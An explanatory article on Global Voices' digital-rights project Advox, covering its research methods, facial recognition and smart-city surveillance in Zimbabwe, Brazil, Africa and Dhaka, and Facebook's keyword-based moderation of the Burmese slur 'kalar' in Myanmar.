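# Global Voices Advox on algorithmic harms, AI surveillance and automated moderation outside the West

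## What Advox is and how its reporting is made

Advox is the digital rights project of Global Voices, a nonprofit newsroom that publishes in many languages. The newsroom's contributors, mostly volunteers, write about the places they know. Global Voices grew out of an international bloggers' meeting at Harvard in December 2004. The university's Berkman Center for Internet and Society hosted the meeting as part of a larger conference, and the Open Society Institute helped make it possible, according to Open Society Foundations' *Global Voices Online* (2004). Two fellows of the center founded the organisation: Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing and Tokyo, and Ethan Zuckerman, a technologist and Africa specialist. Global Voices began as a simple blog and a manifesto, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It still has no office, and its legal home is a Dutch foundation,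 Stichting Global Voices.

Sami ben Gharbia, a Tunisian blogger and free speech advocate, founded Advox in 2007 as Global Voices Advocacy. Over the next decade, much of its work concerned people in trouble for what they had written online. Global Voices' *Advocacy* lists campaigns for the jailed Egyptian blogger Alaa Abd El Fattah, for the Zone9 bloggers whom Ethiopia arrested in 2014, and for seven free expression advocates on trial in Morocco, including Hisham Almiraat, who directed Advox from 2012 to 2014. Advox still covers censorship and arrests, but it has given much more room to surveillance since 2022 and to AI since 2025.

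It is unclear who leads Advox now. Global Voices' *About Advox* lists Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer and researcher, as the last director, from 2021 to 2022, and in May 2026 it still listed Ameya Nagarajan as Advox editor. But in her statement for Global Voices' *GV Board Elections 2026 Contractors'/Managers’ Rep. Candidate* (2026), Nagarajan says she was promoted to managing editor of the whole newsroom in May 2025. The core team that Global Voices describes to its contributors has a director for translation and another for Indigenous and marginalised communities, but none for Advox. Most likely, Advox has no head of its own and Nagarajan oversees it along with the rest of the newsroom, under the executive director, Malka Older.

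### Two terms

An algorithmic harm is an injury to people caused by the design, errors or use of an automated system. Digital authoritarianism is the use of digital technology by those in power to watch, censor or manipulate people, under any type of government. When Global Voices (2022) introduced its own research on the subject, it defined the term more loosely, as the use of technology "to advance repressive political interests", and counted companies among the perpetrators. That definition is broad enough to cover some activity in every country.

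Digital authoritarianism and algorithmic harm overlap, but either can occur without the other. A government can cut off the internet before an election with little use of algorithms, and a chatbot can mislead a patient without any government involvement.

Algorithmic harms have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Some harms come from errors. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can return entirely false answers, which is one reason Global Voices limits their use in its own work. Those answers can harm readers who act on them. Other harms occur when a system works as its owner intends. Global Voices' *Unfreedom Monitor* (2023) describes facial recognition as allowing states to identify and follow individuals through public space, and an activist in hiding has most to fear from a correct match. Finlay, in *Global Information Society Watch special edition*,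 quotes a local group's description of digital repression in Myanmar as "intentionally designed to intimidate and control citizens". In other cases, people use software to spread abuse. The Communication Initiative's *The Unfreedom Monitor*, a summary of an Advox briefing paper, gives the example of accounts with links to India's ruling party that trolled religious minorities on social media. Better accuracy would therefore help readers misled by chatbots but put activists in hiding at greater risk.

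### Kinds of output

Readers meet all of Advox's material in the same format on the same site, though its value as evidence varies a good deal.

Most of what Advox publishes is reporting by contributors, which regional editors manage and other editors check for accuracy. Some of the writers are longtime specialists. Oiwan Lam, the China editor, has written for Global Voices since 2006, and Mong Palatino, who edits Southeast Asia, wrote the survey "A decade of digital repression and resistance in Southeast Asia", which appears in Global Voices' *Latest stories*. This kind of reporting can establish that something happened in a particular place, provided the writer saw it or links to a document, but it is weaker on how often it happens. Larger subjects need more support. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) covers an entire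 trade, and claims about a trade depend on evidence from contracts, shipments and leaked records.

An interview is good evidence of what somebody believes or has experienced, but poor evidence of how a system works internally unless the speaker built or ran it. Opinion pieces can supply an argument or a lead to follow. In Global Voices' *Tracing the local impacts of global topics* (2026), a science fiction writer is open about giving an opinion and admits to being "heartened" by an article on Australian artists who resist AI.

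Partner articles, which another organisation wrote and Global Voices published under an agreement, need more care with credit. When the digital rights group Derechos Digitales writes about Latin America, or the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos publish a study, the finding is theirs, whichever site it appears on. Other outlets also republish Global Voices articles, as the magazine *Transitions* did with Dergacheva's in October 2026. Some cases are mixed. *Don't ask AI, ask a peer* (Nagarajan, Prado and Kamran, 2026) introduced a series of essays that Global Voices ran jointly with the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network, and its site GenderIT.

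Advox also does its own research, which Global Voices' *Research* divides into three current projects. UPROAR is a set of essays with the Small Media Foundation on countries whose human rights record is under review at the United Nations. The other two, the Unfreedom Monitor and Data Narratives, use a method that Global Voices developed in 2019.

### The Civic Media Observatory

The Civic Media Observatory is a method for recording and analysing the narratives behind media items in their local context. A media item can be a news report, a meme, a video or graffiti. Global Voices' *The Civic Media Observatory* (2022) defines a narrative as an underlying assumption or belief that shapes how people talk about a subject. Researchers work by hand, without automated tools that sift thousands of posts.

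Edwards (2022), in *How do narratives spread*, followed one database entry with Giovana Fleck, who then led the Observatory. Before the invasion of Ukraine, a researcher on Russia chose an article in state media that reported favourably on a bill to block feminist content online. She entered it in the database and answered a fixed set of questions about what the article implied that an outsider might miss, what local background a reader would need, and how people had reacted. She then looked for the same idea in other news media and in WhatsApp and Telegram messages, and recorded it as a narrative titled "feminism is a Western concept that poses a threat to Russian society", which is close to the words of those who spread it. She added key terms and a list of the people and groups involved so that others could repeat the search.

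Researchers then score civic impact from -3, for hateful or disinforming material likely to cause harm, to 3, for material that is accurate and expands understanding. The article on the feminism bill received -1, the score for items that are false, misinforming, inaccurate or biased. Researchers can also propose a next step, such as further research, a place in the newsletter or a warning to a partner at a technology company. Five editors review what goes into the public database.

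The -1 is a researcher's considered judgment about what the article might do. Nobody measured whether it changed a reader's mind about feminism, and the method does not require that. Researchers instead consider hypothetical effects based on what they know about the country. "We are not predicting the future," Fleck told Global Voices. The scale also combines accuracy and harm in a single number, so a truthful article that puts somebody in danger has no obvious score. Global Voices asks the same questions of every item and has teams test their descriptions on one another, which makes entries easier to compare but cannot guarantee that two researchers would give the same score.

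The method is most useful for identifying subtext. On Hindu nationalist Instagram pages, an Observatory researcher in India found a montage that called the Black Lives Matter movement in the United States a hoax. The montage never mentioned Muslims, but the researcher read it as an attack on them that applied a racist story about Black Americans to Indian Muslims. The comments below the post supported this reading. A keyword search for anti-Muslim abuse would probably have missed the post.

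Edwards reports that during the coup in Myanmar, the Observatory and Meta worked together to protect activists online and to remove harmful content and profiles that the researchers had identified. Meta has also funded Observatory research, which creates a possible conflict of interest when the Observatory examines Meta itself, as it has in Brazil.

### The Unfreedom Monitor and Data Narratives

The Unfreedom Monitor applies this method to digital authoritarianism. In its first phase, from January to March 2022, researchers covered 11 countries: Brazil, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Morocco, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan, Tanzania, Turkey and Zimbabwe. Four more researchers worked across borders on data governance, speech, access and information. They asked why governments clamp down on digital spaces, which technologies and laws they use, and how citizens and other states respond. Besides media items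 and narratives, the database holds incidents, technologies, people and places. These entries are linked, so a user can take one government's justification for a shutdown and look for it elsewhere.

A second phase began in June 2022. Global Voices' *Access the Unfreedom Monitor database* (2022) lists five countries as new in this phase, although two of them, Ecuador and Tanzania, were already on the first list. By the final report of August 2023, the project had run for 18 months and covered 20 countries.

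Advox picked the first 11 countries to give a spread of political systems, human rights records and relations with companies. This is a sensible way to find variety, but it can't be used to estimate how common something is. According to the project's own description in the directory Civic Tech Field Guide (2023), the data are not statistically representative, and any figures refer only to the material in the set. One country may have twice as many incidents in the database as another simply because its researcher recorded more of them.

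Some of the project's conclusions go further than its evidence allows. Global Voices reported "a strong correlation" between declining press freedom and growing digital authoritarianism in the countries it studied, but the project used no statistical methods, so the phrase can only mean that researchers noticed the two together. The briefing paper also calls surveillance the practice most likely to emerge in any country, democratic or not, but 11 hand-picked cases cannot support a claim about prevalence. Its observation that a handful of companies, many of them in democracies, supply many different governments is better supported, because each documented sale is evidence however the cases were chosen.

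Data Narratives, the successor project, spent a year studying how people in Brazil, El Salvador, India, Sudan and Turkey talk about the use of data in government, and who gains from each narrative. It examined arguments about data systems but did not test the systems themselves.

### Two series on AI

Global Voices has grouped its AI stories under two headings. The first is the special coverage "AI in the Global Majority", from 2025. It uses the term "Global Majority" for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West, who make up most of humanity. In the introduction, Global Voices (2025) observed that research and debate had centred on Western countries and China, and set out to cover the rest of the world. It took no single position on AI, and noted that some Indigenous leaders were building their own AI tool while other Indigenous activists opposed AI altogether.

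The same introduction contains a commitment to republish only stories written by humans. Global Voices' general AI policy, from March 2025, is a little looser. It bars articles, translations and illustrations that come "entirely or mainly" from generative tools, which leaves room for some assistance. Outsiders cannot easily check whether either promise is kept.

The second heading is "Human perspectives on AI", the April 2026 issue of Spotlight, a new monthly series in which all the regional teams write on one theme. Its articles covered AI at the US and Italian borders, surveillance in India, the conflict in Colombia, and resistance to data centres in Latin America and Asia. An Observatory column criticised the stories that promoters tell about AI in El Salvador's health system. Global Voices (2026) told readers, "We can only publish as many articles as we can afford," and offered one additional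 article from each region if donations reached $10,000.

### Local knowledge, selection and money

The case for Advox rests on people who can read the montage in India or the state media article in Russia as a local would, and who were there before the international press arrived. An outside researcher with a translation tool can't easily replace them. But the same people decide what to look at. Edwards found that Observatory researchers choose the narratives they judge most important and, partly to avoid burnout, follow their own interests, while editors suggest topics to cover blind spots. For Spotlight, according to Global Voices' *Anatomy of a coverage* (2026), the teams favour topics likely to resonate across borders, so a harm that only makes sense locally is less likely to be chosen. The volunteers are also unevenly spread. Advox speaks of more than 800 contributors in 130 countries,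 while Global Voices credits Lam alone with 5,619 posts and Palatino with 3,500. If Advox has published nothing on face-scanning cameras in a country, it may be because it has no writer there.

Advocacy also affects which stories Advox covers. Advox says openly that it wants to change policy, and many of the Zone9 bloggers wrote for Global Voices, which campaigned for them as friends. Systems that work tolerably well, or that the people under them welcome, are therefore less likely to get a story, though this doesn't make the reports false.

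Global Voices' *Special thanks* lists the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Dutch organisation Hivos as present or past supporters of Advox, and Google and Meta among the donors to Global Voices at large. Its funding principles rule out money given to influence decisions, though Global Voices acknowledges in the same document that every form of funding is "also a form of dependency". In July 2025, after several governments had cut foreign aid, Global Voices (2025) appealed to readers for $250,000 and said that digital rights groups had suffered in particular. The MacArthur Foundation's *Stichting Global Voices*, a list of its grants to the organisation, shows $1.5 million for almost four years from 2022 and $500,000 for two years from 2026, about a third less per year. Nagarajan said in her election statement that she wanted Global Voices to get back to a level where people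 can work more hours.

Translation, the other main argument for Advox, also depends on volunteers. Global Voices' *Our People* has an appeal for volunteer translation managers in more than 20 languages, including Amharic, Burmese, Hindi, Swahili, Turkish and Urdu. Filip Noubel of Global Voices gave the example of Myanmar in an interview for Edgeryders' *Global Voices*. He said that stories about atrocities there often appear first in English because the newsroom cannot edit in Burmese, and that even a translated story still has to reach readers, perhaps through Burmese media in exile.

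## Facial recognition, city cameras and biometric identity

Facial recognition software compares faces with stored images, either to confirm a claimed identity or to search for a match. At a passport gate, it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their document. On a street, where passers-by have not claimed an identity, it compares every face with every image on a list.

Facial matching works the same way at a passport gate and on a street camera. Travers explains in *Algorithmic Coloniality*, a 2024 study of Zimbabwe, that the software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, turns them into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares it with the templates in a database. Two pictures of one person rarely give identical templates, so the operator must set a threshold for how similar they have to be to count as a match. Loosening the threshold identifies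 more of the people the police want but also flags more strangers. An error at a passport gate usually sends one traveller to a human officer, whereas a street camera makes so many comparisons that even a low error rate produces many errors.

The "safe city" packages that Chinese companies sell in Africa often include thousands of cameras with face and number-plate recognition, plus a control room from which police can follow movement in real time, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. Such a system can find fugitives if it has a watchlist, and can identify almost anybody if it is linked to a population register. Heidi Swart, a journalist interviewed for ADF's *Invasive surveillance tech violates Africans' freedoms* (2026), pointed out that stored footage then gives an accurate map of a person's movements over time. ADF is a magazine of the US military's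 Africa Command, which has its own reasons to dislike Chinese equipment. Biometric ID systems, which use bodily features such as fingerprints or faces to register people for identification or voting, matter to camera networks even when a government builds them for elections, because they can supply the reference pictures for face recognition.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk past a set of cameras and the police want 50 of them. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. It therefore finds 45 of the 50 but also raises about 100 false alerts. Fewer than a third of the roughly 145 alerts are correct, even though the software ignores 99.9% of the people who are not wanted.

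The cause is the base rate, the share of wanted people in the crowd. If the police wanted 5,000 of the same 100,000 people, the same software would give 4,500 correct alerts and 95 false ones. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. If it cut false matches to one in 10,000 and detection to 70%, the police would get 35 correct alerts and 10 false ones, but the software would miss 15 of the 50 wanted people. A longer watchlist increases false alerts, since more strangers will resemble somebody on it.

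The harm from the 100 false alerts depends on how officers respond. Each person loses a few minutes if officers compare the two pictures and ask for an identity card, but may spend the night in a cell if officers make an arrest first.

### Zimbabwe's voter roll and the CloudWalk deal

In January 2020 Advox published a case study of Zimbabwe in a series with The Engine Room, a nonprofit that researches technology and civil society. In earlier elections, Zimbabweans could vote by showing an ordinary identity card. For the 2018 election, they had to give their photographs, fingerprints, identity numbers and home addresses to a new digital roll. Opposition parties had pressed for biometric registration, hoping to get rid of "ghost" voters. On polling day, according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench*, poll workers asked only for the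 ordinary cards and did not check faces or fingerprints. Officials never explained why.

The reported intimidation didn't need biometrics either. Ruling party agents went door to door writing down the serial numbers on registration slips, and a community group reported that the agents told some voters the party could use the numbers to find out how they voted. Global Voices places this on the day after the election. But Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, The Engine Room's own study, cites the election commission condemning the practice in January 2018, six months before the vote, so it must have started by then. Baker also gives its reported extent as 31% of voters. Neither account shows that a slip number could reveal a vote, but the threat could work as long as voters believed it.

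This is function creep, the use of data or a system for something other than its original purpose. Text messages sent to some voters before the election may be another instance. They appeared to come from the ruling party and correctly named the candidates in each recipient's area. In a 2022 follow-up, Global Voices reported that the commission responded to complaints about the messages by admitting that somebody had hacked its database, though this does not establish how the party got the numbers.

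The CloudWalk deal was separate from the voter roll, although Advox presented them as one story. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, signed a framework agreement with Zimbabwe's government in March 2018. It covered a financial service network, security at airports and stations, and a national face database, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. The voter roll had other suppliers. Baker names the China-based Laxton Group for the registration kits and Ipsidy, an American company, for the technology to remove duplicates.

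Advox's chief worry was that CloudWalk would train its software on Zimbabwean faces and so get better at recognising dark-skinned people. The agreement made this possible, but there is little evidence that it happened. Later in 2018 CloudWalk was still waiting for the government's database and training on data it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Baker found that the government then realised what the data was worth and demanded better terms, and that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision made an offer. Despite its headline, Biometric Update's later *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* claims only that the company was "getting nearer" to such a database, and it relies on Global Voices.

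The fear of exclusion was better founded. The Engine Room's researchers held seven interviews and six focus groups in March and April 2019, too few to measure anything, as Baker acknowledges, but enough to show how people fail to get an identity card. An office might serve 50 people a day and turn away the 51st, who lost their place in the queue by the next morning. Officials wanted a bribe before they would telephone another registry. One transgender person got a card only after human rights lawyers intervened. These problems came from paper records and clerks, and would carry over to a new card. Many participants also thought that digital ID and facial recognition could make the streets safer, but feared what the police, the army or political parties would do with the data.

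Since then, the arguments over the roll have continued and the cameras have spread. Before by-elections in March 2022, civil society groups alleged that up to 177,000 voters had ended up in new constituencies. The commission replied that it was constantly updating the roll. More recently, CITE's *Zim's AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns* described cameras capable of facial recognition in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls, and reported lawyers' warnings that no specific law authorises mass surveillance in public. Facial recognition is software that an operator can add to existing cameras, as Travers notes, so a passer-by cannot tell from the hardware whether it is on.

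### Concerts, buses and stadiums

Unlike Zimbabwe's voters, who knew that they were giving the state their fingerprints, the crowds at Rio de Janeiro's free beach concerts may not have known that the authorities were scanning their faces. In *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape*, a partner article from June 2026, Balla describes what her organisation, Derechos Digitales, documented at the concerts. When Madonna sang to more than 1.5 million people on Copacabana beach in May 2024, the authorities used drones and facial recognition cameras, and the military police also increased their monitoring of social media, according to a Brazilian media report. Lady Gaga's concert a year later had 18 checkpoints with facial recognition, and the arrangements for Shakira's in 2026 were much the same.

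Balla writes that the Lady Gaga operation left "nearly 2,000 people potentially scanned". This can hardly be right, since it would mean about 110 people per checkpoint at a free concert on a beach that had held 1.5 million the year before. It may be a slip for two million or a count of something narrower, and it needs confirmation from the original alert or the police before anyone repeats it. Balla gives no count of alerts, arrests or mistaken stops for any of the concerts, so readers can't tell from her account how well the cameras performed. At the invented error rate used above, a crowd of 1.5 million would set off about 1,500 false alerts.

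In a milder case, Chile's Transport Ministry announced a pilot in 2025 that would let passengers pay fares with their faces if they signed up. Balla objects that this could permanently link a person's biometric identity to their daily journeys. She adds that Chile's new data protection law was not yet in force and that the country had no authority to supervise it. She concedes that the designers may not have intended surveillance. A travel card registered in someone's name leaves a similar trail, but a passenger can replace the card, unlike their face.

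Brazil has gone furthest, with compulsory facial recognition at the entrances of stadiums that seat 20,000 or more. Such a system is more intrusive if it also checks each fan's face against a list of wanted people than if it only compares it with the photograph registered for the ticket. According to Balla, the national data protection authority detected irregularities and opened investigations into 23 clubs. She does not describe the irregularities or any outcome, so the investigations show only that the regulator had cause to look and was willing to. She adds that mistaken matches have led to detentions, often with a disproportionate effect on Black people. This is her most serious claim and needs evidence, but her article gives no cases or figures to support it.

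### Two billion dollars of cameras

Advox's largest recent claims about surveillance concern Africa. Bencherif (2026), in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, argues that repression on the continent now relies on software bought on credit and presented to the public as a safety measure. He draws on a March 2026 study published by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, with the African Digital Rights Network. The study found that 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance, meaning networks of cameras and sensors linked to a command centre and often to police databases.

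The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) is based on country reports by researchers who drew on knowledge of their own countries, according to its abstract. The Open Society Foundations, which have also supported Advox, funded the work. The spending total is a minimum because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine, according to a footnote to the institute's press release, which IPS published as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria ($470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million) account for more than half of the total. Mauritius has little more than a million inhabitants, so spending is a poor guide to how many people a government watches, let alone how harshly it treats them.

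Bencherif goes well beyond this evidence when he says that the institute's mapping shows cameras clustered "where opposition parties organise, not where ordinary crime is highest", as if this held for the whole continent. The IPS release makes this claim only about Mozambique. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study and directs the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, was even more careful in IPS's *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), saying that cameras had "reportedly" gone up in areas of Mozambique with strong opposition.

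Advox had made a similar argument about Zimbabwe in Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023), which noted that police had put cameras in the opposition strongholds of Harare and Bulawayo. These are also the country's two largest cities, where any traffic department would start. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, describes the police cameras there as traffic monitoring, installed with help from the Chinese company Huawei. Showing political targeting would require a street-by-street comparison of camera positions with votes, crime, population and traffic.

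Mozambique's history suggests that governments may also buy surveillance cameras because the contract itself benefits someone. Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) relayed a local newspaper's report that the government had ordered 450 cameras for Maputo and Matola, without competing bids, from a company owned by a former president's son.

Bencherif states that crime numbers are not decreasing. The researchers reported only that they had found no compelling evidence of a reduction in serious crime or terrorism. According to ADF, Tony Roberts, the other editor, told the magazine Jeune Afrique that they had not observed any effort to measure effectiveness in any country. A modest benefit could therefore go unnoticed, but governments that borrow hundreds of millions of dollars for public safety should collect the figures and be able to show some benefit.

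The evidence that governments use facial recognition against opponents is stronger for Uganda than for Zimbabwe. In its release on Zimbabwe, the institute said only that government critics fear the technology is being used to target them. A month later, Wakabi said the authorities in both countries were using it to identify and monitor activists and protesters. For Uganda, *False Promise of Biometrics*, an investigation by the journalism nonprofit Lighthouse Reports, describes a $126 million Huawei deal for face and plate recognition, and a national ID system that supports surveillance of politicians, journalists and human rights defenders.

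### The trade in surveillance

Governments buy these systems as packages. Chinese companies supply cameras, software, training and maintenance, and Chinese state-linked banks often lend the money. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million loan from China's Eximbank that the borrower must spend on Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. The buyer then depends on the same companies for repairs and upgrades. Guinea's military government, which banned all protests in 2022, approved a $56 million loan from the same bank for 324 camera sites in eight cities, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 8*.

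China dominates this market, but companies from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell to the 11 governments, and Zimbabwe has made a facial recognition deal with Mulk International of Dubai, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reported. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, warned that some of the alarm about Chinese systems came from documented abuse and some from assumptions. His distinction is still useful, because a contract proves that a government has acquired the means to watch people, but not whom it watches. The magazine *Transitions* introduced Dergacheva's October 2026 article on the surveillance market by saying that AI's main danger in authoritarian regimes is "the ability to suppress any protest", a claim that sales records cannot establish.

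### Dhaka's traffic cameras

The traffic cameras in Dhaka, Bangladesh's capital, seem to do some good, which makes them harder to criticize. On May 7, 2026, the city's police began enforcing traffic law with software. When a vehicle runs a red light or crosses the stop line, a camera reads its number plate and records a few seconds of video. The software looks up the owner in the road authority's database and files a case without human involvement, according to Global Voices' *AI cameras are surveilling the roads in Dhaka, Bangladesh* (2026). Owners can watch the video of the offence online. They can no longer avoid a case by bribing the officer at the junction or naming an influential relative.

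Drivers have noticed the cameras. Prothom Alo's *AI magic on Dhaka streets* describes vehicles stopping behind the line at a junction where police previously had to run about to stop them, and in July The Daily Ittefaq's *AI cameras transform Dhaka traffic as road discipline improves* (2026) described a motorcyclist who waited at a red light on an empty road at one in the morning. The police's case counts are consistent with this. They reported about 1,000 cases in the first ten days, from cameras at five major junctions, and only about 1,500 in all by July 1, according to the Daily Observer's *AI camera network expanded in Dhaka* (2026), although the network had grown several times over. Drivers may have learned quickly, or the police may have filed only some of what the cameras caught. Crash and injury figures would be a better measure of safety than either count.

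The unfairness in Dhaka comes mostly from the system's reliance on number plates, not from facial recognition. The vehicle's owner faces the case and loses points from a licence that starts with 12, even if someone else was driving. The system cannot identify battery rickshaws without number plates, which make up a large part of the traffic. B M Mainul Hossain, a professor at the University of Dhaka, told Global Voices that success would depend on transparency, a right of appeal and a clear policy on unregistered vehicles.

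Police may also come to use the cameras to find wanted people. The Dhaka Tribune's *AI cameras catch violators, police eye fugitives* (2026) reports that police are building a database of more than 100,000 listed criminals and fugitives and plan to extend the cameras to about 500 locations. A senior officer said that the project does not include facial recognition, but also that alerts on wanted people are technically possible once the police add their images. Another officer said that the present system is about 20% of what is planned. Investigators can already use the footage to trace suspects and vehicles from one junction to the next. Drivers who welcome honest red-light fines have not agreed to these other uses by doing so, and a search of Dhaka's crowds against 100,000 faces would be fully subject to the base-rate problem.

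### Consent, error and law

Critics object that these systems identify people without consent, that the law does not limit them, and that their errors and uses harm minorities and political opponents most. The systems did identify people at Rio's concerts without consent, and a Brazilian fan who must show a face to see a match has not meaningfully consented. Neither had the Zimbabwean farmworkers who told The Engine Room that they gave up their data because they were "pushed by starvation". But police also identify fugitives without their consent. Roberts accepts digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals but rejects recording everyone else to find them, which is an objection about proportion. Courteney Mukoyi, who directs a Zimbabwean legal foundation, similarly told CITE that speed cameras may be proportionate while nationwide facial recognition to follow people's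 movements may not be.

Better accuracy would reduce the errors but not the misuse. Baker warns that training software on more diverse faces, as the CloudWalk deal allowed, could even add to the harm by eroding Zimbabweans' privacy.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors give people some protection, even under dictators. If a ruler lowers the threshold for calling someone a risk, the system punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if he raises it, the system misses real opponents. Because dissidents are rare, most alarms are false. A system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people for ten threats will flag thousands of innocent people. People also adapt by wearing masks or leaving their phones at home, and local officials falsify numbers to please their superiors. In Iran, street cameras used to detect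 women without headscarves did not keep millions from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by shooting people, and may have killed more than 30,000.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI can suppress any protest, but it is weaker as a general reassurance. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", but the arithmetic depends on the error rate. If the software in the invented example wrongly matched one person in 100,000, the crowd would produce a single false alert. Their argument is stronger for predicting who will rebel, because there is no stored picture of a future dissident to match. They grant that AI can confirm someone's identity when the state already suspects them, as it does well-known activists. The political damage from errors also depends on whether anyone can hold the ruler accountable. If the police are willing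 to detain all 145 people in the example, false alerts are not much of a problem for them.

A system can be even less accurate and still frighten people. In Zimbabwe in 2018, the serial number on a slip of paper was enough to scare people. Bencherif and Wakabi both argue that people stay away from protests because they expect the cameras to identify them. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that this happens, but call the deterrent a bluff that can stop working once people see the system fail.

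The premise about law has the strongest support. Wakabi says that none of the 11 African countries has a legal framework that can balance security against rights, and the study found no adequate redress in any of them for people harmed by mistakes or abuse. Even firm supporters of the cameras have reason to want a judge's approval for searches, a limit on how long police keep footage, and an appeal process that works. Such rules would barely weaken the security case for the cameras, and Dhaka could keep its red-light fines.

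Legal challenges to facial recognition require a court that the government obeys. In 2019, cameras in the Moscow metro correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. He took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, when the court held that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates privacy, but Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority in 2022.

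## Content moderation across languages and platforms in conflict

Automated moderation is the use of software to remove, demote or flag posts, with or without human review. It can remove posts that the rules allow (over-removal) or leave up posts that the rules forbid (under-removal). Facebook made both errors in Myanmar when moderating the same word.

### How platforms moderate a post

The simplest tool is a keyword rule, which checks each post for banned strings of letters. It works from the first day but ignores meaning. A classifier is more flexible. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled as breaking the rules or not, and it scores each new post by how closely it resembles the ones that broke them. The platform might automatically delete posts with very high scores, and send those with middling scores to a human reviewer or show them to fewer people. Users can also report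 a post, which queues it for review by software or a person. Users can usually appeal if their post is removed, though software may handle the appeal too. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these steps led to a particular post's removal.

Automated and human moderation both work worse in languages in which a platform has invested little. A classifier needs many labelled examples, and for many languages few exist. Those few may come from the standard written language, while people post in dialect, mix in English or spell everything in Latin letters. If the platform has few reviewers who know the language, reports wait longer and appeals go to people who misread the post. Reviewers' mistakes can then become labels in the next round of training.

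Scarce training data can make a classifier miss more posts that incite violence and also remove more harmless ones. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each incite violence. In the language with plenty of training data, the classifier catches 900 of these and wrongly removes 100 harmless posts. In the other, harmless posts and those that incite violence get similar scores, so the classifier catches only 600 and wrongly removes 1,000 harmless posts. The company can raise the score required for removal until only 100 harmless posts come down, but the classifier might then catch just 200 of the posts that incite violence.

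Burmese text is also hard for software to process. Writers do not normally put spaces between words, so software cannot easily tell where a word begins. In 2017, most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, an encoding that stores Burmese script differently from Unicode, the international standard, so two posts that looked identical on screen could be stored as different strings.

### Chairs, camels and a slur

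In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar", a Burmese word for people of Indian origin. Nationalists used it as a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. AFP's *Rising Islamophobia in Myanmar* (2017) described an uproar among users on May 29. A few days later, Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) collected examples of the removed posts.

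A rule that removes every post containing the letters of "kalar" also removes posts containing the Burmese words for chair ("kalar htaing"), split pea ("kalar pae"), camel ("kalar oat") and curtain ("kalarkaar"). One user tested this by writing about wanting to sit on a chair, eat split pea curry and watch an Indian film, and the post was removed.

Engineers could protect harmless words by adding exceptions, so that the rule ignores "kalar" when "htaing" or "pae" follows, as Zin Win Htet, a user quoted by Global Voices, proposed. But these exceptions would not have protected another user's pun about back pain, in which "ku" ("cure") and "la" (which makes a question) together look like the slur. Nor would they help people who write about the slur. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that Facebook had banned the word, Facebook removed his post and barred him from posting for 24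 hours. His post contained the word, and only the rest of the sentence showed that he was not insulting anyone.

Anyone who wanted to use the slur could change the spelling. Zin Win Htet broke up the word with symbols in his own comment, presumably to keep it online.

Global Voices relied on screenshots and users' accounts. It gave no figure for how many posts Facebook removed and had no statement from the company about its method. Still, string matching is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer who knew Burmese would be unlikely to mistake the word for "chair" for an insult. *Who Owns a Word?*, from the American digital rights group EFF, contrasts the removals with a 2017 blog post by Richard Allan, then a Facebook policy executive, who wrote that judging hate speech requires context. Allan's post discussed "kalar" and admitted that Facebook had had trouble enforcing its rule correctly.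 WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that upset users blamed the local technologists who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts.

### Incitement against the Rohingya

Three months later, Myanmar's military began the operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Calls to attack them stayed on Facebook. In August 2018 Reuters reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments and images that attacked Rohingya or other Muslims. One post urged readers to kill every "kalar" they saw, but Facebook's translation tool rendered it in English as a remark about a rainbow, so a reviewer who relied on the tool would not have seen the call to kill.

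Critics of Facebook's part in the violence say that it hosted incitement, that it was slow to remove it, and that its software amplified it by recommending it to people who had not looked for it. They often treat these claims as one, although each needs its own evidence.

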